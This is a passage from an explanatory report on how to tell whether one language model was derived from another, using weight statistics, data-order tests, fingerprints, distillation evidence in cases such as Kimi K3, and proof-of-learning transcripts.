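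The second test also works on models of different sizes, and it can show which parts correspond. Meta has said that it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning (removing parts of) Llama 3.1-8B. The larger model has 32 blocks, each an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, and the smaller has 28. Zhu and colleagues compared every block of one with every block of the other, 896 pairs in all, and counted a score below 1 in 10,000 as a match. Chance alone would produce about 0.09 matches. They found a match for all 28 blocks of the smaller model, in the original order. Only blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no counterpart, so Meta apparently removed every sixth block starting with the eleventh. In the first block, the 8,192 remaining hidden units came from throughout the original 14,336.

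The same method matched 13 of the 16 blocks in the even smaller Llama 3.2-1B. It may have missed the other three because Meta trained the model further after pruning.

Some models reuse only certain kinds of weights from another model. StripedHyena-Nous-7B contains some layers taken from Mistral-7B. Zhu and colleagues applied the pairing statistic from their first test to individual matrices and found strong matches in the embedding table and in several attention matrices of the first block, but none in that block's G and U.

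### Fingerprints that cancel the disguise

The second test requires running both models. Other researchers look for quantities they can compute from the weights alone and that reordering doesn't change.

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) uses the attention layers, where two matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine which earlier words the model draws on. The model's output depends on their product, W_Q W_Kᵀ, so a thief can disguise a copy by changing both matrices while keeping the product the same, much as 2 × 3 and 20 × 0.3 both equal 6. The thief can also reorder the product's rows and columns, so *SELF* uses its singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches space in different directions and don't depend on the order of rows or columns. It also uses the eigenvalues of a related product, W_Qᵀ W_K, which neither disguise changes. Fine-tuning has little effect on the singular values,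 because none of them can move by more than the size of the change to the matrix.

*SELF* also protects against false accusations because it uses only the weights, so an accuser has no inputs to choose. Zhang and colleagues show that with HuRef, an earlier method, a dishonest accuser can choose inputs that raise the scores of unrelated models.

Thakur and Khoury use the feed-forward layers. If W_in is the matrix leading into the hidden units and W_out the one leading out, reordering or rescaling the units cancels in the product M = W_out W_in. But the products from unrelated models also resemble each other, because training tends to produce large values of the same sign along the diagonal. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the average diagonal value from every diagonal entry:

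R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of rows and I is the identity matrix. If M has rows (−4, 1) and (0, −2), the average of the diagonal is −3, so R has rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The lineage score is the average cosine between the R matrices of corresponding blocks.

One of Thakur and Khoury's benchmarks uses tiny networks instead of language models. It has 52 pairs, and each network processes lists of 48 numbers. Their score and the plain cosine both separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly. When Thakur and Khoury disguised the networks by shuffling and rescaling the hidden units, the plain cosine's AUC fell to 0.80, while their score's AUC stayed at 1.

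They also tested 45 pairs of small GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights:

| How the second model was made | Pairs | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Merging in a LoRA adapter | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuning for one pass | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Setting 30% to 70% of weights to zero | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distillation into fresh weights | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
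| Independent training | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

On full-sized models, Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna scored 0.996. CodeLlama scored only 0.336 after its long additional training on code, but seven unrelated models of the same design all scored 0.0004 or less. This gap is very large, but ranking a score against those of seven unrelated models can't give a p-value below 1 in 8.

A thief can also remove the similarity through training. On the tiny networks, lowering the score to the level of unrelated models made performance 1.5% worse, and getting it reliably below that level made performance 12% worse. The loss might be smaller or larger on a language model.

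Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that their score would fail if a thief rotated the coordinates that all the layers share. They consider Llama models safe from this because each layer first multiplies the coordinates by learned scale factors, which a rotation would interfere with. But Zhu and colleagues prove that a thief can still rotate the coordinates without changing the model's outputs, by moving the old scale factors into the neighbouring matrices, rotating everything, and choosing new scale factors. On three models disguised this way, one of HuRef's scores fell from about 1 to between 0.03 and 0.16, no higher than for unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues' second test still detected all three.

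This disguise should also defeat Thakur and Khoury's score, and the *SELF* score if the analyst ignores the scale factors. Multiplying those factors back into the attention matrices would restore the singular values, so the *SELF* score looks easier to repair.

### Similar models that share no weights

Some fingerprints measure broader features that can be similar even in models that share no weights. One approach runs two models on the same texts and compares their activations as a whole using centred kernel alignment (CKA). The REEF method treats CKA scores below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated.

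Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found two problems with using CKA to test whether one model was built from another. CKA is biased upwards when there are few texts and many activations per text. Two sets of random numbers scored 0.976 with 200 texts and 8,192 activations per text, and a corrected formula reduced this to 0.001. But even with the correction, seven pretrained models with no derivation relationship scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against each other, so the usual threshold would have flagged every pair. Versions of the same models with random weights mostly scored much lower, which suggests that training on similar data makes models more alike. In one case, a base model was closer to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

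Tang and colleagues instead propose comparing how activations change from layer to layer. They report that this better distinguishes related models from unrelated ones, including after pruning and merging.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, take on the broader task of distinguishing three relationships: models of independent origin, models of different sizes from the same series, and models fine-tuned from the same base. For every layer, they compute the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared singular values, or equivalently of its squared weights. They then correlate the lists of these values for two models. Across more than 110 pairs, the scores were generally lowest for independent models, higher for models from the same series and highest for models with a shared base.

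Two models from one series can resemble each other because their developer used the same training recipe, even if neither contains any of the other's weights. This resemblance could help identify the developer of an anonymous model, but it is risky as evidence of copying. Chen and colleagues criticize a weight-matching method, AWM, for giving such pairs scores as low as those of independent models. Those low scores may be correct for a licensor, who only wants to know whether someone reused its weights.

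### Which model came first?

Most of these scores are the same whichever model the analyst starts with, so they can't show which one is the parent. Thakur and Khoury say that identifying the parent requires outside information. The tests by Zhu and colleagues also can't distinguish a parent and child from two models built from the same parent.

A change that is hard to reverse can indicate which model came first. Anyone can round 16-bit weights to 4 bits, but the rounded file doesn't contain the digits needed to restore the originals. Pruning Llama 3.1-8B to get Llama 3.2-3B is a far simpler explanation than the reverse, which would have required Meta to insert four new blocks at regular intervals and thousands of new hidden units in each layer.

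Comparing a group of related models gives more information than comparing a pair. It can show the shape of the family tree, though not which model is the root. Suppose a developer made three models from one base with LoRA adapters of rank 16. Subtracting the base from any of them leaves a matrix of rank 16, while subtracting one of the three from another generally leaves rank 32. This places the base at the centre of the group, but it doesn't prove that the base came first. The developer could have made the central model from one of the others with a rank-16 adapter and then derived the remaining two from it.

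A model can also have two parents. If a developer averaged the weights of two published models, each weight of the result satisfies

W = a × W₁ + (1 − a) × W₂

with the same a throughout. If the parents' weights at some position are 2 and 4 and the suspect's is 3.2, then a is 0.4. An analyst can estimate a from one layer and test it on the others. A good match across millions of weights would be hard to explain in any other way, though further training after the merge would blur it.

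Dates and records are usually the most convincing evidence of which model was built from the other, especially checkpoints from before the two models diverged, which a thief would have to fake.

### Recovering a missing parent

Sometimes a developer publishes several fine-tuned models but keeps their common base private, perhaps because the base lacks safety training. If the developer used LoRA, a method called Spectral DeTuning can recover the base from its descendants. Each published matrix Wᵢ is the sum of the same unknown base W and a different low-rank change Mᵢ, so the method looks for the W that makes

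Σ ‖Wᵢ − W − Mᵢ‖²

as small as possible, where no Mᵢ may have a rank above r. It alternates between two steps, starting from the average of the published matrices:

1. Subtract the current estimate of W from each Wᵢ. Keep only the r largest singular values of the result, and use this as the estimate of Mᵢ.
2. Subtract each estimated Mᵢ from its Wᵢ, and average the results to get a new estimate of W.

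Two descendants aren't enough to identify the base. Suppose the true base is a 2 by 2 matrix of zeros. The first descendant has a 1 in the top left corner and the second has a 1 in the bottom right, with zeros elsewhere. Both differ from the base by a matrix of rank 1. They also both differ by a matrix of rank 1 from the matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, so the analyst can't tell whether that matrix or the zero matrix is the base. A third descendant filled with ones rules out the second candidate, because the difference between them has rank 2. Real weight matrices have dimensions far larger than the rank of a typical adapter, so a few descendants with unrelated adapters should leave only one base that fits.

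The method depends on the changes having low rank. If the developer fine-tuned every weight freely, almost any base would fit equally well.

### Miqu and Pangu

Zhu and colleagues applied their first test to Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. The test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ when comparing Miqu with Llama 2 70B. Two other models with the same architecture gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. This is strong evidence that Miqu and Llama 2 share weights, because the test compares thousands of individual hidden units and unrelated models showed no effect.

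The evidence was much weaker in a dispute over Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model that Huawei released on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's smaller Qwen-2.5 14B. Huawei had supposedly used upcycling, in which a developer copies parts of an ordinary model several times to form the "experts" of a larger one, which uses only some of its experts for each token.

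HonestAGI calculated the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer and compared how it varied from layer to layer in the two models. Zhang (2025) reports in TMTPost that the correlation was 0.927 and that Pangu's published code contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reports that Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. It also reports that the analysis had since been deleted from GitHub, though an archived copy remained. Huawei said its code referenced other open-source projects in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes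 Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, also covered the denial in *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*.

The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, and Huawei's answer is consistent with that. The notice doesn't show where the weights came from, since a developer can train a new model with someone else's code.

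The correlation is also weak evidence, because it reduces millions of weights in each layer to a single number. Suppose the standard deviations in four layers of one model are 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, and those in another are 2.0, 2.1, 2.5 and 2.6. Their correlation is about 0.96 because both lists rise with depth, even if the models have no weights in common. Similar architectures and training settings could easily produce this trend.

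Chen and colleagues tested this kind of statistic on models with known relationships. Pairs with a shared base scored high, but the scores of independent models and of models from the same series overlapped substantially. If Huawei had copied Qwen, we would therefore expect a high correlation, but one can also occur without copying. Chen and colleagues' measure of a matrix's size has a similar weakness. When the average weight is close to zero, as it usually is, the standard deviation is that measure divided by a constant, and dividing by a constant doesn't affect a correlation.

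Upcycling would have left more direct evidence. It normally copies the attention matrices, so if Pangu was upcycled from Qwen, large parts of its matrices should still match Qwen's row by row, either directly or after the analyst undoes a reordering. Both models are public, so anyone can check this.

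## Can derivation be shown from a model's outputs alone?

The owner of the original model cannot compare weights when the suspect model runs behind a chat interface and its operator keeps the weights private. The owner can then only send the suspect model prompts and study its answers, or collect text it has already produced.

Similar answers are not enough to show derivation. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an earlier test that counts how often two models pick the same next token. Two Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights each, trained separately on nearly the same data, scored 0.798, while one of them and its own fine-tuned version scored only 0.771. The test gave the separately trained pair a p-value of about 1 in 100,000, so it would have wrongly identified one as derived from the other.

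### The order of the training data

Language models remember texts from late in training slightly better than texts from early in training. If someone builds on a model, the new model should inherit this pattern. (The recency probes described earlier look for a similar pattern in a model's activations.) Kuditipudi and colleagues turn this into a test that the original model's owner can run:

1. Draw a random sample of texts from the original's training data, and note the position of each in the training run.
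2. Get the probability that the suspect gives to each text.
3. Subtract the log-probability that an unrelated reference model gives to the same text, because some texts are easier to predict than others.
4. Rank the texts by the result, and compute the correlation between this ranking and their positions.

The p-value is valid because the owner shuffled the data before training. A sample of four texts, for example, could have come in 24 orders, all equally likely. If the suspect has no connection to the owner's run, the chance that its scores rise in exactly the order of training is 1 in 24. This holds even if the suspect trained on all four texts many times and scores one of them very differently from the rest, because none of that affected the owner's shuffle. The owner therefore doesn't need a matching set of texts that the suspect never trained on, which most membership tests need but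 lack.

With 100,000 texts, chance alone produces correlations of around 0.003. The real correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test requires a lot of text. A good reference model reduces the amount required. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, 20 million tokens gave a p-value of 0.21 without a reference model, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a sister model trained on nearly the same data in a different order.

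Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 public models fine-tuned from Pythia. For 25 of them, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ on at least one version of the training order. The other four were among the smallest models tested, and three of them had become much worse at predicting ordinary pretraining text, with a loss of 4.5 to 5.6 instead of about 3. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that the makers of these models would have escaped detection only by damaging them, though the maker of a narrowly specialized model may not mind that damage. All 12 OLMo-family models had p-values below 10⁻⁴. Unrelated models, including Llama 3 8B, had p-values above 0.1 on the Pythia orders.

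The main text gives the sample size for these Pythia tests as 100,000 tokens per model, but the appendix gives it as 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens, or 6.4 million tokens. The appendix must be right. One of the base models had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴², which requires a correlation of about 0.08 with 100,000 sequences. With 100,000 tokens, the correlation would have to be about 0.64, far above any that Kuditipudi and colleagues report.

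Further training weakens the pattern slowly. A 7-billion-weight OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass over the data after training on another 544 billion tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ from 64 million tokens of queries. A later version, after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴, but this took 256 million tokens of queries.

The test found a mistake in Pythia's documentation. A model labelled as trained on deduplicated data showed no trace of that data's order (p = 0.91) but a clear trace of the full data's order (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

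### When the suspect gives only text

Many services don't reveal probabilities. In that case, the owner can give the suspect model the first 16 tokens of a training text and check whether it produces the text's actual next token. With one attempt for each of 3 million texts, this test gave a p-value of 0.00016 on an OLMo model. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1 mini in May 2025, a test with 64 million tokens of training text would have cost about $180.

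Showing derivation is even harder if the owner can't query the suspected model and has only text that someone may have generated with her model, such as posts from a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose two methods. One counts the short word sequences that the text shares with each batch of training data, and checks whether later batches have more matches. The other repeats the last part of the original training several times with the data in new random orders. If the text came from the original model, that model should give it a higher probability than the retrained copies do.

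| What the owner can get | Model tested | Amount of text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 29 Pythia fine-tunes | 6.4 million tokens each | At most 10⁻⁸ for 25 of them |
| Answers to her own prompts | OLMo, 7 billion weights | 3 million prompts | 0.00016 |
| Existing text, by matching sequences | Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 19.2 million tokens | 0.00026 |
| Existing text, by retraining | A model with 3 million weights | 320 tokens | Below 0.001 |

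Both methods for existing text weaken or fail after further training. When the Pythia model had trained for 10% longer, the median p-value from matching sequences rose to 0.044, even with 19.2 million tokens. The retraining method stopped working on the small model once the suspect had trained on extra data equal to 1% of the original run. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried this method on a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, using two existing checkpoints as the retrained copies, and report a median p-value of 0.0014 from 640 tokens. But with only two copies, the original would come first by chance one time in three, so this figure depends heavily on assuming that the scores follow a bell curve.

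### What the owner must have kept

To run any of these tests, the owner needs a record of the order of the training texts, and she has to persuade others that it is genuine. Someone who can query the suspect could fake such a record by sorting any collection of texts by the probabilities the suspect gives them. A court would need proof that the record was made before the owner could query the suspect. Developers may also be unwilling to reveal their training data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only some texts, such as the Wikipedia articles.

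A low p-value shows that a model is connected to the order of the training data, but not necessarily to another model's weights. Pythia models of different sizes were trained separately on the same data in the same order, and the test gives all of them tiny p-values for that order. The test would presumably also flag a new model trained from scratch on a published dataset in its published order, even though its developer copied no weights.

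### Planted triggers and crafted prompts

Before releasing a model, its owner can train it to answer a secret trigger prompt with a random string. If the string has 40 random bits, an unrelated model has less than one chance in a trillion of producing it. A match is strong evidence as long as the trigger stays secret, but this method can't help with a model that is already public. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone with the weights can remove planted triggers by targeted erasure. Fine-tuning can also destroy a watermark that a model has learned to put in its text, according to work that Kuditipudi and colleagues cite.

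Prompt-based fingerprints use quirks that the model already has. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the owner picks two random tokens and searches for text that makes her model slightly more likely to start its reply with one than the other. The difference has to be slight, because a large one might also appear in unrelated models. The search also makes all other tokens unlikely, so that fine-tuning doesn't easily replace both with a third. The owner repeats this for many pairs of tokens and counts the pairs for which the suspect model favors the same token.

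An unrelated model that agreed on each pair independently with probability one half would agree on 80 or more of 100 pairs less than once in a billion tries. Real unrelated models may agree more often, so Hu and colleagues set the threshold using models they know to be unrelated. They tested models derived from five base models, 463 by further training and 230 by rounding the weights, and report a high detection rate with almost no false positives. Most of the models they missed had lost a lot of general ability.

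Other fingerprints of this kind fare worse after further training. Zhang and colleagues tested ProFLingo, which uses prompts crafted to get particular answers, on descendants of Llama 2. It scored 0.52 for Vicuna, which had trained on 370 million more tokens, 0.28 for a Chinese version with 13 billion more, and 0.14 for Llemma with 700 billion more. A finance model with only 5 million extra tokens scored 0.24, so the amount of training isn't the only factor. Low scores also make it hard to set a threshold. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that in ProFLingo's own tests, two separately trained Mistral models scored 0.70 against each other, higher than any fine-tuned version of the first did.

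### Sets of possible ancestors

A model may have several ancestors, for instance if someone fine-tuned a model that was itself fine-tuned from another. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a method for finding a set of candidates that contains all the true ancestors with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method measures how much each candidate's answers differ from the suspect model's, and tests whether all candidates are equally far away. If they aren't, it adds the closest one to the set and repeats the test on the rest, until no candidate stands out.

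Qiu and colleagues tested public models with up to 3 billion weights, using 100,000 prompts. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both 96% of the time. It contained 2.1 models on average, so it rarely included an unrelated one. They also found that the signal was weaker for more distant ancestors.

The 95% guarantee holds only in the limit of very many prompts, and it covers the risk of missing a true ancestor but not the risk of naming a false one. Qiu and colleagues' proof that the set will contain only true ancestors also assumes that every ancestor is closer to the suspect than any unrelated candidate is. The two Pythia models at the start of this section show that separately trained models can violate this assumption. Qiu and colleagues also propose using a high p-value as evidence that a model is not derived from any of the candidates. This is risky because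 further training may have hidden the similarity.

### Distillation copies no weights

A developer can also train a new model on another model's answers, starting from random weights. The weight tests in the previous section classify the two models as independent. The data-order test might detect the link, because a model's text carries a faint trace of the order of its training data, and a new model trained on enough of that text might inherit some of the trace. Kuditipudi and colleagues didn't test this, and the inherited trace would probably be too weak to use.

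An accuser therefore has to rely on the suspect model's writing style, its outputs about its own identity, and records of who queried the original model. All three came up in 2026, when Anthropic and the US government accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude models to build Kimi K3.

In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026), language models guessed which company's model had written a story or article. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no more than 35% of texts from eight other companies. The models usually mistook the writing of Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, and that of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's. Desai and colleagues mention distillation as a possible reason. But a model that knows the style of the three largest companies best may also tend to name them when unsure,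 and Kimi K3 could have picked up Claude's style from the many Claude texts on the public web.

### Models that call themselves Claude

Soon after Kimi K3's release on 16 July 2026, a screenshot of the model introducing itself as Claude circulated, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, then analysed the model's answers statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them.

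A model claiming to be another model is weaker evidence of derivation than it appears, because many models get their own names wrong. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, found a wrong name in about 8% of answers to short questions, usually ChatGPT or Claude. Kimi models mostly claimed to be Claude. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that Kimi K2.5 answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it was ChatGPT when asked a question in Chinese. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were more easily confused about whether they were Claude than about whether they were each other. Training on web pages full of chatbot conversations could cause such mistakes without deliberate distillation.

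One of Greenblatt's findings is harder to explain this way. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that when he wrote the beginning of K3's answer, K3 continued with exact version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which Claude models never give when talking about themselves. K3 therefore can't have learned this habit just by imitating what Claude says about itself. Such names appear in the technical records of requests to Claude, so training on those records would explain the habit. But they also appear in public code and documentation, so the finding makes distillation more likely without proving it.

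### What the account records show

Anthropic's evidence comes mostly from its records of customer accounts. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 fake accounts to send Claude more than 16 million queries. The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* attributes more than 3.4 million of these to Moonshot. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies allegedly used services that resell access to Western models, with one network running tens of thousands of accounts at once.

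In July, White House science director Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Kratsios described an internal Moonshot platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. Researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the claim, and some pointed to the technical innovations of Moonshot's Kimi K3 itself (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China's commerce ministry has said such accusations have no factual or legal basis.

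Account records can be good evidence that someone collected many answers from Claude, but they don't show how the answers were used, since a company might also use Claude to write code or to compare it with its own model. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's judgement about who was behind the fake accounts. Even if Moonshot trained on the answers, the records can't show how much they contributed to K3's abilities. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, considers distillation clearly part of the explanation for those abilities but nowhere near all of it.

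A further accusation in September complicates the evidence from K3's outputs. According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using 5,380 fake accounts to pass its customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. In one case, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests. If this is true, an answer from Moonshot's chatbot that sounds like Claude, or says it is Claude, may have come from Claude. An analyst should therefore test the published weights on her own computers or through another provider. That has been possible since 27 July. Willison notes that seven other providers were already offering K3 that day.

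A company could get better evidence by watermarking its model's answers, as the third section described for publishers. But people post chatbot answers online, so a faint watermark in a new model could also come from ordinary web pages.

### Hidden traits and shared starting points

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training text. Cloud and colleagues (2025), who call this subliminal learning, made a language model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model on those lists, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal much more often. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way.

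The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different bases. A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and giving the teacher its new trait changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On any given text, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. If the student now takes one training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

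η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying this step by Δ gives η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's new weights, and generally moves towards them, whatever the text is about. If the two models started from different weights, J would be different for each of them, and the student's step need have nothing to do with Δ.

This suggests a test of ancestry. An owner could give her model an odd trait, have it write neutral text, and fine-tune the suspect model on that text. If the suspect acquires the trait, the two models probably share a starting point. Cloud and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed traits to each other, and an OpenAI employee told them that both models had started from the same initialization.

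The test requires permission to fine-tune the suspect, which most chat services don't give. It couldn't show which of two models came first, or whether one was built from the other or both from a common parent. If the trait didn't transfer, that would be weak evidence of independence, because long separate training might also block the effect. The test also wouldn't help with Kimi K3 if, as seems likely, K3 and Claude started from different random weights. K3 could then have learned only what Claude's answers contained, such as their facts, phrasing and style, and it could have found much of that in other people's copies of Claude's text.

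## How can a developer prove how a model was trained?

When a rival accused Upstage of building on a Chinese model, the company answered with training logs and checkpoints. Records like these contain far more information about a model's training than anyone could recover from its final weights, but a dishonest developer could fake them afterwards. In proof-of-learning, a verifier tests the records by re-running parts of the training.

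### What a proof-of-learning contains

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning for ownership disputes and for outsourced training, in which a company pays others to do some of the computation and wants to be sure that they did it correctly. The prover trains as usual and saves a transcript containing:

- the weights after every k steps
- the index numbers of the examples in every batch
- a hash of those examples, which is a short code that would come out completely different if anyone changed them
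- the settings, such as the learning rate and the optimizer

The prover encrypts the transcript so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date. A thief who copies the file can't claim to have had it first. If the training data are private, the prover can withhold them until the verifier asks for particular batches. The hashes prevent the prover from then inventing data to fit the checkpoints.

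### Re-running the largest updates

The verifier then proceeds as follows:

1. Check the starting weights. If the developer claims to have started from random values, a statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) compares each layer's weights with the distribution the developer named. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
2. For each epoch (one pass over the data), measure the distance between each checkpoint and the next, and select the Q segments with the largest distances.
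3. Load the checkpoint at the start of each selected segment and train for k steps with the recorded batches and settings.
4. Compare the result with the next recorded checkpoint. Reject the transcript if the distance is greater than a tolerance δ.

Unless a verifier checks that the starting weights are random, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, record them honestly, and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. Jia and colleagues tried this check on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50. At least one layer failed after an average of seven training steps for ResNet-20 and one for ResNet-50, when both networks were still barely better than guessing.

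The verifier re-runs the largest updates because a thief who wants to save work has to leave a gap in the training record. Jia and colleagues simulated a thief who trains a new network for a while from a random start, fine-tunes the stolen one for an epoch, and presents the two records as one run. Every step is genuine except the jump from the new network to the stolen one, which was much larger than any honest update. Re-running the largest update in each epoch would catch this jump. With 390 steps per epoch, a verifier who instead re-ran one random step per epoch would have a 1 in 390 chance of including it.

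A thief who knows Q can evade this check by using a huge learning rate for Q steps in every epoch, so that these genuine updates are larger than the jump and are checked instead. Jia and colleagues suggest also checking some updates at random, or testing the checkpoints' accuracy, which such large steps would probably reduce.

### Allowing for hardware noise

The verifier's re-run almost never ends at exactly the recorded weights. Processors can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and each small difference affects the steps that follow. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 twice for 200 epochs on small photographs, using the same starting weights and the same batches. The two final networks were 95.5% as far apart as two networks trained independently. When they repeated one step at a time, always starting from the recorded weights, the largest error was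 about 0.1% of that distance.

Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the error for a whole run to 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They didn't help with ResNet-50.

The tolerance δ must be larger than the error of an honest re-run and smaller than the distance between unrelated networks. The error depends on the hardware, network, data, learning rate and segment length, so the verifier has to calibrate δ for each case. As a rule of thumb, Jia and colleagues suggest setting δ to the average size of a few training updates. They found that saving a checkpoint once per epoch, as many developers already do, kept the error well below the distance between unrelated networks.

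If the prover saves only one checkpoint per epoch, each epoch is a single segment, and re-running the largest segment in every epoch means repeating the entire training. In general, the verifier repeats a share Qk/S of the training, where S is the number of steps per epoch. With ten checkpoints per epoch and Q = 1, this share is 10%, but over 200 epochs the prover would have to store 2,000 checkpoints, or 32 terabytes for a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights. The verifier would also see almost all the training data, because the chance that a given example never appears in a re-run segment is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion.

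*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, reduces how much the scientist has to store. The scientist publishes a single code computed from the hashes of all the checkpoints in an epoch, and then keeps only the segments that the verifier selects. The verifier needs the weights in these segments, not just their hashes, because even the slightest hardware noise would give the re-run weights a different hash.

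### The claim that faking costs as much as training

Jia and colleagues say that their analysis and experiments show that faking a proof takes at least as much work as training. Their main argument concerns a thief who has the final weights and tries to work backwards to a random start. To undo one step, the thief must find earlier weights W_(t−1) that satisfy

W_(t−1) − η ∇L(W_(t−1)) = W_t

where η is the learning rate and ∇L the gradient of the loss. The unknown weights also appear inside the gradient, so the thief has to guess and correct. Checking one guess takes one gradient computation, about as much work as a training step. In experiments on a small network, going backwards took at least ten times as many of these computations as training did. Taking fewer, larger backward steps produced records that failed the re-run. On the ResNets, the weights at the end of the backward path also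 failed the test for a random start.

This is a good argument against working backwards, but Jia and colleagues state the general claim only as a conjecture, and it covers only numerical methods for solving this equation. Later researchers found several other ways a thief might construct a false record. The conjecture also concerns only the amount of work required, and a developer that wants to hide its training data may be willing to do more work to create a false record than it did to train the model.

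### Fixing the seed and the order in advance

Choi and colleagues call their version of the problem Proof-of-Training-Data. They allow the prover to use any practically feasible amount of computation to hide the real data. Many false transcripts lead to the right weights. In the simplest one, training starts at the final weights and takes no steps. A more careful prover could choose a convenient starting point, or craft training examples whose gradients push the weights towards the final ones.

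Choi and colleagues therefore take away the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer has to compute the seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H is a hash function, ∘ joins pieces of data end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer may choose, which allows it to try several seeds. Public random number generators use s to produce the starting weights and the order of the examples. The developer holds out the last examples in this order as a validation set.

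A liar has to know the weights at the moment the model trains on an example to craft one that pushes them in a particular direction. But changing even one character of the dataset changes the seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Choi and colleagues argue informally that finding a false dataset that still leads to the desired weights would take an impractical number of attempts. They don't prove this, and the argument fails for simple linear models, which end up at nearly the same weights from any start.

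### Testing the transcript against the weights

The developer could still follow the rules for the seed and then make up the checkpoints, hoping that the verifier won't re-run the false segments. Choi and colleagues' main contribution is a cheap test for every segment. It uses the fact that a model is slightly better at predicting texts it has just trained on. They define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on text d

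where both losses use the checkpoint W. Suppose a model's average loss is 3.30 on the validation set and also on the texts of the next segment. After training on that segment, the loss is 3.28 on the validation set and 3.23 on the segment's texts. Their memorization has risen from 0 to 0.05. In the experiments, memorization was usually highest at the checkpoint immediately after a text's own segment, and then faded.

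This is membership inference under much better conditions than an outsider has. The verifier has checkpoints from just before and just after the model supposedly trained on a text, and can average over thousands of texts. The validation set is chosen at random, using the seed, from the same source as the training data, so differences in date or style don't skew the test. The verifier uses evidence from the weights to confirm or refute the records the developer supplies.

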